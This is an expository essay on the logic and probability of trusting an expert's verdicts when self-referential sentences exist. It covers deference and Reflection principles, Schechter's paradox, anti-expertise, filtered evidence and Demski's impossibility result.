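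The figures depend on how the teacher answers teacher-Liars. If it always answers yes to them, the learner's probability should be 0.81 after a yes and 0.01 after a no. Who chooses the sentences matters more. Someone who knows that no more questions are coming can offer the learner bets on ψ only on days when the teacher has answered yes, and win 0.891 each time. The learner's probability is correct on average over all days, but not over days chosen by someone better informed.

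A learner that conditions on the teacher's yes can at least recover. When it learns that ψ was the last question, it conditions on that too, and its probability for ψ drops to 0. A learner that copied the yes still gives ψ a probability of 0.99, because copying applies only to verdicts, and this information is not one.

### The teacher's record

Teacher-Liars can also damage the learner's trust in the teacher's other verdicts. A common way to estimate a teacher's reliability is to assume that each answer is correct with the same unknown probability r. The learner represents its uncertainty about r by a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of correct and incorrect answers. With Beta(99, 1), the expected value of r is 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99. Each correct answer adds 1 to the first parameter, and each incorrect answer adds 1 to the second.

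Suppose the learner asks about ten teacher-Liars, sees that all ten answers are wrong, and scores them as errors. The distribution is now Beta(99, 11), and the expected value of r has fallen to 99/110 = 0.90. The learner will expect the teacher to be wrong about one ordinary sentence in ten, even though the teacher is as good at ordinary sentences as before. The estimate would return to 0.99 only after 990 correct answers in a row.

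An opponent of the teacher could exploit this, because teacher-Liars are easy to produce. Each theorem gives a new one, such as "The teacher answers no to this sentence, and 0 = 0" or "The teacher answers no to this sentence, and 1 = 1." If the estimate starts from Beta(99, 1), 98 of these sentences lower it to 1/2.

The learner shouldn't count these errors. An observation is evidence about r only if it is more probable under some values of r than others. Every teacher gets a recognised teacher-Liar wrong, however good it is at other sentences, so the error has probability 1 whatever r is, and the learner's distribution over r should not change. The learner goes wrong by assuming that the teacher is equally likely to be right about every sentence.

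If the learner isn't sure whether a sentence is a teacher-Liar, an error should count for something, but for less than usual. Compare a teacher with r = 0.99 and a teacher with r = 0.9. With a sentence that is certainly ordinary, their chances of error are 0.01 and 0.1, so an error is ten times as likely from the worse teacher. With a sentence that has a 10% chance of being a teacher-Liar, the chances are

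0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 for the better teacher,
0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 for the worse one.

An error is now only about 1.7 times as likely from the worse teacher as from the better one. This caution protects a good teacher's reputation, but it also means the learner will take longer to recognize a bad one.

### Teachers that give probabilities

A teacher may also give each sentence a probability, as a weather forecaster does for rain. Write W(φ) for the probability that the teacher gives φ. The natural way for the learner to trust such a teacher is to follow the deference principle,

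P(φ | W('φ') = x) = x.

If the forecaster gives rain 0.7, so does the learner. The principle might seem to avoid the problem with λ, since the teacher no longer has to commit itself to an answer. But numbers allow teacher-Liars of their own. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 online post about probabilities that apply to sentences about themselves, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Put the teacher in place of "you" and 1/2 in place of 30%, and the result is a sentence μ with

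μ ↔ W('μ') < 1/2.

The deference principle fails for every value x that the learner thinks possible.

- If x is below 1/2, then μ is certain given W('μ') = x, so the conditional probability is 1 instead of x.
- If x is 1/2 or more, then μ is certainly false given W('μ') = x, so the conditional probability is 0 instead of x.

A teacher that only ever gives 0 or 1 is equivalent to the yes-or-no teacher, and μ works exactly like λ. Probabilities between 0 and 1 reduce the learner's loss. If the teacher gives μ probability 0.6, a learner that copies the number buys a bet on μ for 0.6 and loses the full 0.6. If the teacher gives 0.4, the learner sells the bet for 0.4, pays out 1 and again loses 0.6. The smallest possible loss is 0.5, when the teacher gives exactly 1/2.

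The deference principle is also impossible to satisfy for μ when it uses intervals, which are more realistic than exact values. A learner that thinks W(μ) could be anywhere in some range may give each exact value probability 0. The conditional probabilities in the exact-value principle are then undefined, so that principle has no consequences for μ. The interval version requires that, given that W(φ) is between a and b inclusive, the learner's probability for φ is also between a and b.

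1. Suppose the learner gives some positive probability to W(μ) being between 1/2 and 1. Given that it is, μ is false and has conditional probability 0. The principle requires a value between 1/2 and 1, so the supposition is wrong.
2. The learner must therefore be certain that W(μ) is below 1/2. This is equivalent to μ, so P(μ) = 1.
3. But the learner is now certain that W(μ) is between 0 and 1/2, so the principle requires P(μ) to be at most 1/2. This is a contradiction.

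The proof needs only two intervals, which meet at 1/2, and assumes nothing about who the teacher is. Schechter credits an argument of this kind to Catrin Campbell-Moore. It applies to any principle that requires the learner to give φ a probability of at least 1/2 if the expert does, and less than 1/2 if the expert doesn't. The same argument would not work for a test that rose continuously from 0 to 1 instead of jumping at 1/2.

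The learner can also be its own teacher, with P in place of W. The deference principle then becomes

P(φ | P('φ') = x) = x.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought that this principle should be uncontroversial, but Cieśliński and colleagues prove that it is inconsistent with their basic axioms. They use a sentence ν that is equivalent to P('ν') < 1. If the learner gave positive probability to P('ν') = 1, the deference principle would make ν certain given P('ν') = 1. But P('ν') = 1 contradicts ν, so the learner must give P('ν') = 1 probability 0. The learner is then certain of ν, so P('ν') = 1. Because this is proved, Necessitation makes the learner certain that P('ν') = 1, which contradicts the probability of 0 it gave that statement.

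The last step would fail with a separate teacher, because the learner's certainty about ν doesn't determine what the teacher thinks of ν. So exact values are enough to refute deference to oneself, but refuting deference to a separate teacher requires intervals when the learner is uncertain about W(μ).

Van Fraassen's better-known principle, Reflection, has the learner defer to its own future self. Cieśliński and colleagues argue that their proof counts against this principle as well. A learner that gets no new evidence for a while may end up with the same probabilities it started with, and deferring to its future self then amounts to deferring to its present self. They also report Campbell-Moore's result that the closed-interval version of Reflection is inconsistent with the same axioms.

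The learner and the teacher can still agree on average. Suppose the learner thinks that W(μ) is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal chances. μ is true if it is 0.4 and false if it is 0.6, so P(μ) = 0.5. The learner's expectation of the teacher's number is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5,

which is the same. This equality follows from the deference principle wherever the principle holds, so one might take it as a sign that the learner defers to the teacher. But when the learner hears the number, it should move to 1 if the number is 0.4 and to 0 if it is 0.6. It treats the teacher's lower number as proof that μ is true.

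The averages can also agree for numbers other than 0.4 and 0.6. If the teacher's number is either a, which is below 1/2, or b, which is 1/2 or more, the averages agree whenever the learner assigns probability b/(1 − a + b) to a. So we can't determine by checking averages whether the learner should follow the teacher's verdict on μ once it arrives.

The agreement depends on the learner's uncertainty about the verdict. If the learner already knows W(μ), P(μ) has to be 0 or 1, and neither can equal W(μ). A teacher could prolong the uncertainty by keeping W(μ) so close to 1/2 that the learner can't tell which side it is on. The reasoner in *Logical Induction* learns to handle sentences about its own probabilities in this way.

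### Sentences about which every verdict is right

Replacing "no" with "yes" in λ gives a sentence τ with

τ ↔ the teacher answers yes to 'τ'.

τ is true if the teacher answers yes and false if the teacher answers no. Either verdict is right, so a learner that copies will do almost as well as one that conditions, though the copier stops at 0.99 or 0.01 when it could be certain. τ resembles "This sentence is true", which Kripke classes as ungrounded because nothing determines whether it is true. The teacher's answer determines whether τ is true, but τ gives the teacher no reason to prefer either answer.

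The learner therefore finds out only how the teacher answered, which tells it nothing about the teacher's judgment. Suppose the teacher decides each answer by tossing a coin, and the learner starts with Beta(1, 1), for which the expected value of r is 1/2. If the learner counts correct verdicts on 98 sentences like τ as evidence of reliability, it reaches Beta(99, 1) and expects the coin to be right 99% of the time about everything. As with teacher-Liars, the learner should leave its estimate unchanged, because a correct verdict on τ has probability 1 whatever r is.

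Predictions can also come true because someone made them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a weatherman warns that a midnight tsunami will cause deaths along the shore. People come to watch the wave, and some drown. His forecast was correct, but if everyone there came because of the warning, it would have been false had he kept it to himself. A learner judging how well he forecasts should not count this success.

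A teacher that gives probabilities can still mislead a learner that defers to it. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the teacher gives it a probability of at least 1/2. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the sentence is certainly true, so the learner is less confident than it should be. If the teacher gives it 0.4, the sentence is certainly false, so the learner is too confident. The deference principle holds for this sentence only if the teacher gives it 0 or 1, and either number would be correct.

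## Which principles of trust in an expert survive?

The deference principle also fails for some ordinary sentences. It requires the learner to adopt the teacher's probability even if the teacher is drunk, has forgotten something or doubts its own judgment. Philosophers have proposed weaker principles for such cases. Because these require less of the learner, they might also hold for teacher-Liars.

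### Deferring to one's future self

Write P₀ for the learner's probabilities today and P₁ for its probabilities tomorrow. Van Fraassen's Reflection is

P₀(φ | P₁('φ') = x) = x.

Reflection implies that today's probability for φ is the average of the values it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Van Fraassen first defended the principle by arguing that someone who violates it will accept bets, some today and some tomorrow, that together are sure to lose money. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he gives a different argument, about a weather forecaster. One evening, the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, even though his manual shows that his morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data come in overnight. The evening forecast is clearly defective. Van Fraassen concludes that today's opinion must lie within the range of opinions one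 might hold tomorrow, which is a weaker requirement than Reflection.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects counterexamples to the original Reflection principle. In one, the drug LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you can fly this way. In another, you are eating spaghetti but expect to forget this and remember only that you have spaghetti at 10% of your dinners. Reflection then requires you to be only 10% confident now that you are eating spaghetti, even though you can see it in front of you.

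According to Briggs, Reflection follows from the probability axioms if the learner is certain that it will update by conditioning and that its evidence will be true. Briggs also assumes that the learner knows its present probabilities and will learn exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive propositions. Under these conditions, tomorrow's probability for φ will be x exactly when the learner has learned some B on the list with P₀(φ | B) = x. Averaging P₀(φ | B) over all such B gives x again, as Reflection requires. A learner that expects to take LSQ or forget its dinner doesn't meet the conditions, so it needn't obey Reflection.

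For other cases Briggs offers a corrected formula,

P₀(φ | P₁('φ') = x) = x − D,

where D is the amount by which the learner expects x to exceed what its evidence will support. Suppose you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he can convince you completely either way. Given that you will be certain of heads, your probability for heads today should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so D is 0.05.

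Let ω be equivalent to "tomorrow I will give ω a probability below 1/2". If the learner met Briggs's conditions for ω, it would know that after learning B its probability for ω would be P₀(ω | B). It would therefore know, given B, whether ω was true, so P₀(ω | B) would have to be 1 if it was below 1/2 and 0 if it wasn't, which is impossible. No learner can meet the conditions for ω, however good its memory and judgment, so Briggs's qualified principle survives because it doesn't apply to ω.

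The corrected formula does apply. If tomorrow's number is 0.6, ω is false, D is 0.6 and the formula gives the right answer, 0. But the formula follows from the probability axioms, so it holds for any future self, however confused. The learner has to work out how wrong 0.6 is before it can calculate D, so the formula doesn't express trust in the number.

Van Fraassen's weaker requirement can also hold for ω, but only while the learner is unsure which side of 1/2 tomorrow's number will fall on. If it knew that the number would be below 1/2, it would be certain of ω today, and its probability of 1 would be outside the range of possible values for tomorrow's number.

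### Experts and gurus

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes two ways of deferring completely to an advisor. To treat a weather forecaster as an expert is to follow the deference principle about the weather. This would be a mistake if you had secretly been seeding the clouds and the forecaster, who didn't know, put the chance of rain at 5%. You should then adopt the probability that she would give rain if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru. If w is a probability function the teacher might have, and X is whatever the learner knows that a teacher with that function doesn't, the rule is

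P(φ | W = w) = w(φ | X).

Deferring to an expert's opinion conditional on what you know now deals with memory loss. Suppose Joe had sushi this morning and expects to have forgotten it in a year. His future self will doubt that he had sushi, but would be confident given what Joe remembers now. Joe can defer to that conditional opinion and stay confident.

The guru rule also does better than the deference principle with μ, the sentence equivalent to W('μ') < 1/2. Suppose the teacher gives μ probability 0.6. A coherent teacher can't know that it does, because it would then know that μ was false. A learner that has heard the verdict therefore knows something the teacher doesn't. If X includes the verdict, the rule gives

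w(μ | W('μ') = 0.6) = 0,

which is correct, as long as the teacher gave this verdict some positive probability of being its own. The cost is that the learner can no longer just adopt the number it hears. It needs to know what the teacher would think after learning its own verdict, and for μ it could have worked out the answer without the teacher.

Elga thinks one should rarely treat anyone as an expert or a guru. For example, if a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad.

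### An expert unsure of its own expertise

A learner might instead defer to ideal rationality. Write R(φ) for the probability that it would be ideally rational to give φ on the learner's evidence. The deference principle becomes Rational Reflection,

R(φ | R('φ') = x) = x.

R appears twice because a rational learner should itself have the probabilities R, though it may be unsure what they are. In *Evidence*, Dorst argues that it often should be unsure. Suppose you and a colleague have the same evidence about which of two spoons is longer, and she is less confident than you that it is the top one. If you were certain what the evidence supported, you could attribute the disagreement to her mistake and ignore it. Dorst thinks you shouldn't ignore it, so you shouldn't be certain what the evidence supports.

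This uncertainty is incompatible with Rational Reflection. In Dorst's example, either you or Imani is the expert, meaning the one whose probabilities are rational. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you are 50% confident that she is. Suppose you learn that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert. Only you are 50% confident of this, so you are the expert, and your probability that Imani is the expert drops to 0. Rational Reflection requires it to be 0.5. Dorst proves that principles of this form require you to be certain that the expert is certain what the rational probabilities are.

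Dorst's replacement is Simple Trust,

R(φ | R('φ') ≥ t) ≥ t.

On learning that the rational probability for φ is at least 0.7, one should give φ at least 0.7. An exact value can be evidence against φ if it is lower than one expected, as 0.5 was in Imani's case. A lower bound can only suggest that the value is higher than one thought. If rational confidence tends to go with truth, this is no evidence against φ. Applying Simple Trust to "not φ" gives a matching principle for upper bounds:

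R(φ | R('φ') ≤ t) ≤ t.

Simple Trust holds in Imani's case, but it fails for μ. The proof in the last section that deference by intervals is inconsistent used only the intervals from 1/2 to 1 and from 0 to 1/2. Simple Trust covers one of these and its upper-bound form covers the other, so the same proof refutes Simple Trust, whether the expert is R or a separate teacher. (The reasoner in *Logical Induction* trusts its future self in a similar way, but with a soft threshold.)

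### Schechter's paradox

One could weaken Simple Trust further, for instance by keeping only its upper-bound form with t = 0:

R(φ | R('φ') = 0) = 0.

Schechter calls this Weak Rational Reflection, and it applies only when the condition has positive probability. It follows from Rational Reflection and from Simple Trust. It also follows from a later principle of Elga's, a version of the guru rule with R as the guru, at least if there are only countably many candidates for R. The ordinary objection to Rational Reflection is that learning the rational probability provides new information, which may be a reason to move away from that probability. The objection doesn't apply here, because conditioning on something with positive probability never raises a probability of 0.

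The principle is equivalent to

R(φ and R('φ') = 0) = 0.

In words, it is irrational to give any probability to "it is raining, and it is irrational to give rain any probability". Schechter compares this with G. E. Moore's observation that it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it."

Schechter, in an article published in the journal *Analysis* in 2024, derives a contradiction from this principle using a sentence ρ with

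ρ ↔ R('ρ') = 0.

1. R(ρ and R('ρ') = 0) = 0, by the principle.
2. R(ρ and ρ) = 0, because ρ is provably equivalent to R('ρ') = 0.
3. R(ρ) = 0, because "ρ and ρ" is equivalent to ρ.
4. ρ, because line 3 is equivalent to ρ.
5. R(ρ) > 0, because lines 1 to 4 prove ρ, and whatever has a proof has positive rational probability. This contradicts line 3.

The only logical laws the proof uses are simple ones about "and". It doesn't use reductio or the law that every sentence is true or not true, so someone who blames one of these for the Liar needs a different response here.

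Line 5 is the most doubtful, because it treats an argument from the weak principle as a proof. An ideally rational learner could satisfy the principle for ρ by giving ρ probability 0, if it didn't realize that it was doing so. ρ would then be true, and the learner would be certain that it was false. Schechter replies that defenders of such principles regard them as something like conceptual truths, which one may use in proofs. The paradox also requires only that the learner give line 1 some positive probability, since line 1 implies ρ. So a learner that satisfies the principle for ρ must be certain that it doesn't, which is a strange result for a principle that is supposed to guide rational belief.

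There is no contradiction when the teacher is separate from the learner. Let σ be equivalent to "the teacher gives σ probability 0", and let the learner trust the teacher when it gives a sentence probability 0. By the reasoning in lines 1 to 3, the learner gives σ probability 0, so the learner is certain that the teacher gives σ more than 0. The learner may well be right, because a careful teacher can give σ a probability of one in a million, which makes σ false and the teacher almost exactly correct. A teacher that can only answer yes or no will be wrong about σ whichever answer it gives.

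Schechter considers five replies to the paradox and thinks that the best may be to reject the weak principle, though it would then be hard to see what acceptable principle of deference to rational probability could remain. The weak principle forbids an extreme form of epistemic akrasia (believing something while thinking that one shouldn't). Philosophers disagree about milder forms. Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, rejects the intuition that one's opinions must line up with one's opinions about what they should be. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, describes a continuing dispute between the many philosophers who think akrasia is never rational and others who defend it in particular cases. But even if a rational person can be more confident of rain than they think they should be, it doesn't follow that they can believe it will rain while thinking they should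 give rain probability 0.

A second reply is to accept that ρ both does and doesn't have rational probability 0. This doesn't help with the Curry-like version of the paradox, which makes every claim certain. One could also deny that ρ has a rational probability, although ρ seems meaningful, or deny that "ρ and ρ" is equivalent to ρ. The remaining reply is to copy Tarski's hierarchy by replacing R with R₁, R₂ and so on, each of which gives probability 0 to every sentence that mentions its own level or a higher one. Even a theorem that mentioned one of those levels would then have probability 0, and no R would behave normally on the whole language.

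### Why the weaker principles look safe

Dorst proves that Simple Trust is consistent with an expert that doubts its own expertise. This doesn't conflict with the arguments about μ and ρ, because Dorst's models needn't contain sentences like these. The model of Imani's case has two possible situations, one in which you are the expert and one in which she is. A sentence can be true in both, in neither, in only the first or in only the second, so there are only four cases to check.

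| φ | φ is true if the expert is | R(φ) if you are the expert | R(φ) if Imani is the expert | "R('φ') = 0" is true if the expert is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contradiction | neither | 0 | 0 | either |
| You are the expert | you | 0.5 | 0 | Imani |
| Imani is the expert | Imani | 0.5 | 1 | neither |
| One of you is the expert | either | 1 | 1 | neither |

ρ would have to be true in exactly the situations where "R('ρ') = 0" is true. No row fits this description, so the model has no place for ρ. A language with the diagonal lemma always contains such a sentence, so a consistency proof that uses models like this one doesn't carry over to it.

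The weaker principles are designed for an expert that lacks information, judges badly or doubts itself. In those cases, the learner should rely less on the expert's number or combine it with what else the learner knows. Making the expert better informed or more rational would also help in those cases, but it would not remove the difficulty with μ. Dorst's case for Simple Trust assumes that an expert's confidence tends to correlate with truth, which is false for μ however good the expert is.

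### Anti-experts

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. An answer that is right half the time, whether φ is true or false, is useless, but one that is certain to be wrong is as useful as one that is certain to be right, because the learner can believe the opposite. The teacher's verdicts on teacher-Liars are certain to be wrong, which makes them the limiting case of bad advice.

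A learner can't treat itself this way. If it is coherent and knows that its probability for φ is 0.8, it gives probability 0.2 to φ being false, and so to its leaning the wrong way. Whatever its probability for φ, the probability it gives to leaning the wrong way can't exceed 1/2, so it can't think that it is more likely to be wrong than right about φ. Egan and Elga prove bounds of this kind on how mistaken you can reasonably think you are about a subject. They conclude that it is never rational to believe that you are an anti-expert. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, replies that this belief can be an improvement for real people, as opposed to ideal reasoners.

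But the learner can prove that it is an anti-expert about G, the sentence equivalent to "my probability for G is below 1/2", because its probability for G is below 1/2 if G is true and at least 1/2 if G is false. The bound applies only to a learner that knows its own probabilities, so a coherent learner can be certain that it is an anti-expert about G only if it doesn't know whether its probability for G is below 1/2.

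A separate teacher raises no such problem. The learner can be certain that the teacher is an anti-expert about μ and still trust it about the weather, as long as the learner's principle of trust doesn't cover μ.

### Trusting the expert only on some subjects

The most direct remedy is therefore to exclude sentences about the teacher from the principle. Elga's forecaster is an expert only about the weather. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) restricts Reflection to "worldly" propositions, meaning those about empirical matters outside one's own mind.

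This restriction makes the original deference principle consistent again, so the weaker ones are not needed. A suitable P assigns probabilities to the teacher's possible verdicts and, conditional on each verdict, gives the worldly sentences the teacher's probabilities. If the forecaster is equally likely to say 0.7 or 0.2, the learner gives rain 0.7 in one case and 0.2 in the other, so before the forecast P(rain) = 0.45. This construction does not work for μ, because choosing the verdict already settles whether μ is true.

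But forbidding certain words is not enough to mark off the safe sentences. Suppose someone wires a lamp to light up exactly when the teacher answers yes to "The lamp is off." The sentence doesn't mention the teacher, yet a learner that knows about the wiring must give it probability 0 after a yes. Arithmetic can also contain hidden teacher-Liars. If the teacher is a machine, PA can define its verdicts, so there are sentences about ordinary numbers that are each equivalent to the statement that the machine rejects that very sentence. Spohn's restriction to empirical propositions excludes these, but the learner then also gives up trust in the teacher's other mathematics, most of which has nothing to do with the teacher. No general rule about subject matter can handle the lamp, because whether the sentence is safe depends on what the learner knows about the wiring.

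The restriction also removes the teacher's testimony about itself, much of which is harmless and useful. Suppose the teacher said yes to φ yesterday, so that P(φ) is now 0.99, and today it says that yesterday's answer was wrong. The restricted principle doesn't cover this correction. The learner can still condition on it, but it needs its own estimate of how good the teacher is at finding its errors. If the teacher retracts 80% of its wrong answers and 1% of its right ones, the probability that yesterday's answer was wrong is now

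(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.45,

and P(φ) falls to about 0.55. The learner has to get the 80% and the 1% from the teacher's record, because it can't take the teacher's word for them.

Excluding fewer propositions would be better, and Spohn considers extending the principles to propositions about one's own probabilities. A learner that trusted its present probabilities on every subject would have to be certain what they were, which G rules out if the learner's language contains G. Spohn objects to applying a companion principle to every subject. That principle says that someone who has become forgetful or confused should defer to their earlier self, and if it covered every subject, the earlier self would have to have known exactly how confused it would become. Spohn therefore excludes propositions about one's present state of mind but leaves room for those about one's state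 of mind at other times.

A similar rule for teachers would let the learner trust today's verdicts on sentences about earlier verdicts, but not on sentences about today's or later ones. Like Tarski's hierarchy, it prevents circles, because each trusted verdict can only be about earlier ones. The learner could then trust yesterday's error report directly. It still couldn't trust the teacher's word that its advice about medicine will be reliable tomorrow, or that none of its verdicts, including this one, is a guess. Both are among the things a learner would most like to know before deciding how far to trust the teacher.

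## Does it help if the teacher is honest and may stay silent?

A teacher that has to answer yes or no is bound to be wrong about its teacher-Liar. Suppose instead that the teacher asserts only truths and may stay silent about anything else. Let λ now be a sentence with

λ ↔ the teacher never asserts 'λ'.

If the teacher ever asserted λ, λ would be false, so an honest teacher never asserts it. That makes λ true and "not λ" false, so the teacher can't assert "not λ" either. It stays silent about both without making a mistake.

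A learner that is certain of the teacher's honesty can work this out for itself.

1. If the teacher asserts λ, then λ is true, by honesty.
2. If λ is true, then the teacher never asserts λ, by the equivalence.
3. So if the teacher asserts λ, it never asserts λ. It follows that the teacher never asserts λ.
4. λ, by the equivalence again.

A coherent learner therefore has P(λ) = 1 without needing to ask the teacher anything. It couldn't confirm λ by observation, because the teacher might still speak tomorrow, however long it has been silent.

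The argument also works with less than complete trust. If the learner is only 99% sure that the teacher is honest, it assigns probability at most 0.01 to the teacher asserting λ, and so at least 0.99 to λ. The learner can also keep the premise that P(φ | the teacher asserts 'φ') = 0.99 for every φ the teacher might assert, which was incoherent for the yes-or-no teacher. For λ this conditional probability would have to be 0, so the learner must be certain that the teacher won't assert λ, which is possible now that the teacher can stay silent.

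Letting the teacher stay silent also makes the Curry-like sentence harmless. Let κ be equivalent to "if the teacher ever asserts κ, then the bridge is safe". A yes-or-no teacher might accept κ just because no other answer could be right. An honest teacher that may stay silent can assert κ only if the bridge is safe, so its assertion is good evidence about the bridge.

### The comparison with Gödel's sentence

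If we replace "the teacher asserts" with "PA proves", λ becomes Gödel's sentence. Raymond Smullyan's miniature version, retold on the blog The Universe of Discourse, uses a machine that prints strings of symbols, some of which are statements about what it prints. NPR\*x means that the machine will never print xx, which is x written twice. If x is NPR\*, the statement becomes NPR\*NPR\* and means that the machine will never print NPR\*NPR\*. If the machine never prints a false statement, it can't print this one, because printing it would make it false. The statement is therefore true.

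The last step, from "the machine never prints it" to "it is true", needs a further premise, though it looks obvious. Gödel argued in the same way in the informal introduction to his 1931 paper. *On the Arithmetical Truth of Self-Referential Sentences* (Salehi and Lajevardi 2016) generalises his argument and examines whether it is valid. *On a certain fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (Lajevardi and Salehi 2023) shows that this form of argument is fallacious without extra premises. It would be enough to add that the theory that proves the equivalence proves no falsehoods. A theory with a false axiom might prove that a false sentence is equivalent to a true statement about it. PA's theorems are true of the ordinary numbers, so the step is safe for λ.

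The parallel with Gödel fails in three places. First, PA's theorems include everything that follows from them, whereas a teacher can assert a sentence without asserting all its consequences. Smullyan's machine can truthfully print NP\*NPR\*NPR\*, which is a different string from NPR\*NPR\* but has the same meaning, that the machine will never print NPR\*NPR\*. Similarly, the honest teacher can assert "The teacher never asserts 'λ'", and the learner can infer λ from that. But if PA proved anything equivalent to its Gödel sentence, it would prove the Gödel sentence too.

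For the same reason, the teacher can vouch for its own honesty about λ by asserting "If the teacher ever asserts λ, then λ". That sentence is equivalent to λ, but the teacher can assert it without asserting λ. A system that accepts every consequence of what it accepts can't do this. In 2025, the philosopher Schwarz applied the point to people. Suppose a machine could list your mathematical beliefs. If they are consistent and you believe whatever PA lets you deduce from them, you can't believe that they are consistent.

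The second difference is that Gödel's theorem, as stated in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?* (Krajewski 1988), applies only to systems whose axioms a machine can list, whereas the argument about λ doesn't depend on what a machine can do. Even a teacher that knew every truth, including λ, would have to stay silent about λ, so the learner shouldn't assume that a silent teacher doesn't know the answer.

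The learner also has a sentence that it cannot consistently assert but the teacher can, so being able to assert λ does not make the learner cleverer than the teacher. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that minds are not machines because a person can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* discusses a reply by C. H. Whiteley, who offered a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so.

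The third difference is that the learner trusts someone else, whereas a system that proves its own soundness trusts itself. Because the teacher is honest, if the teacher asserts κ, then κ is true, and so the bridge is safe. This conditional is κ itself, so the learner can infer κ from honesty alone. But the learner still learns nothing about the bridge, because inferring κ doesn't make the teacher assert it. If the same argument worked in PA for a sentence K equivalent to "if PA proves K, then the bridge is safe", PA would prove K, then prove that it had proved K, and so prove that the bridge is safe.

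### How true statements can mislead

An honest teacher still chooses which truths to assert. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines an arguer selling you a box that may contain a diamond. The law requires him to say only true things, but he needn't say everything he knows.

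Zack Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, takes up another of Yudkowsky's examples. A coin is biased and lands on one side two thirds of the time, but you don't know which side, so you give each a probability of 1/2. Someone who never lies tosses it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses were heads. If the speaker had picked those three tosses beforehand, the odds that the coin favours heads are 2³ to 1, a probability of 8/9. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 2³ to 2⁷, a probability of 1/17. So a learner should condition on the speaker having reported X, not just on X.

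The same applies to mathematics. Suppose the learner gives probability 1/2 to an undecided sentence φ and, independently, 1/2 to ψ, a theorem that the learner hasn't recognised as one. The teacher asserts "if φ, then ψ", which is true because ψ is. Conditioning on this statement rules out one of four equally likely cases, φ without ψ, and P(φ) falls to 1/3. Nine more statements of this kind, each with a new theorem, bring P(φ) down to about 0.001. Statements of the form "φ or ψ" would have raised it. The teacher could truthfully have made all of these statements, of either form, whether or not φ was true.

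*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that if a learner's probabilities are computable, a teacher can push the learner's confidence up and down as far and as often as it likes by choosing the order in which it proves theorems. According to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, this works even if the learner conditions on "X is provable" instead of X.

Sam Eisenstat, a mathematician, found a method that does. His learner models nature as drawing sentences at random, one at a time, and rejecting any that propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") rules out given the earlier ones. Every sentence has some chance of coming next. When the learner hears X, it conditions on X being the next sentence drawn. Whatever the order of announcements, the probability of an unsettled sentence never falls below its chance of being drawn next. The same is true of its negation, which keeps the sentence's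 probability from rising too close to 1.

### Demski's impossibility result

Eisenstat's learner is safe but unimaginative. It never suspects that a hidden law lies behind what it hears, because it expects to hear any such law stated directly. Demski wanted to know whether a learner could be safe and also look for hidden patterns. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (Demski 2020) gives a partial answer, which doesn't address this kind of manipulation directly. Demski calls the two parties the listener and the speaker. He argues that no learner that updates by conditioning can have all four of these properties:

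- **Rich hypotheses.** For any set of statements that a machine could list one by one, perhaps forever, the learner gives some probability to the teacher's listing that set.
- **Belief in honesty.** The learner distinguishes X from "the teacher claims X at time t", or claims-X for short, and P(X | claims-X) = 1 whenever P(claims-X) > 0.
- **Minimal consistency.** The probabilities of a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
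- **Computability.** A machine can calculate the learner's probabilities.

Minimal consistency is much weaker than coherence. In Demski's setup, the learner's probabilities obey the usual laws but need not reflect how arithmetical sentences are logically related, for instance that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. The weaker condition matters because no machine can compute a coherent P over PA exactly, so the result would not be new if it assumed full coherence.

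Taken literally, the first property is too strong. If a teacher claimed X and later claimed "not X", the learner would have to be certain of both and would no longer be minimally consistent. A commenter on the post raised a similar worry. The proof needs only the hypothesis that the teacher is listing the theorems of PA, so we can fix this by limiting the first property to sets of statements that are consistent with PA.

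Demski labels the result a theorem or conjecture and only sketches the proof. With some numbers filled in, it goes like this.

1. Let H be the hypothesis that the teacher will list all the theorems of PA, and nothing else, in a certain order. The learner gives H some probability, say 0.001.
2. Suppose the teacher's claims follow H. Hypotheses that predicted something else drop out, while H keeps its full weight. If the remaining alternatives eventually have only 0.0005 between them, then P(H) = 0.001/0.0015 = 2/3.
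3. H implies that the teacher will sooner or later claim every theorem. So for every theorem X, the learner already gives at least 2/3 to the teacher's claiming X at some time.
4. By honesty, P(X) is at least 2/3 for every theorem X.
5. If PA refutes X, then "not X" is a theorem and has probability at least 2/3. By minimal consistency, P(X) is at most 1/3.
6. A machine that could calculate P to within 0.1 could therefore sort all sentences, answering yes if its estimate was above 1/2 and no otherwise. It would answer yes to every theorem and no to every sentence that PA refutes.

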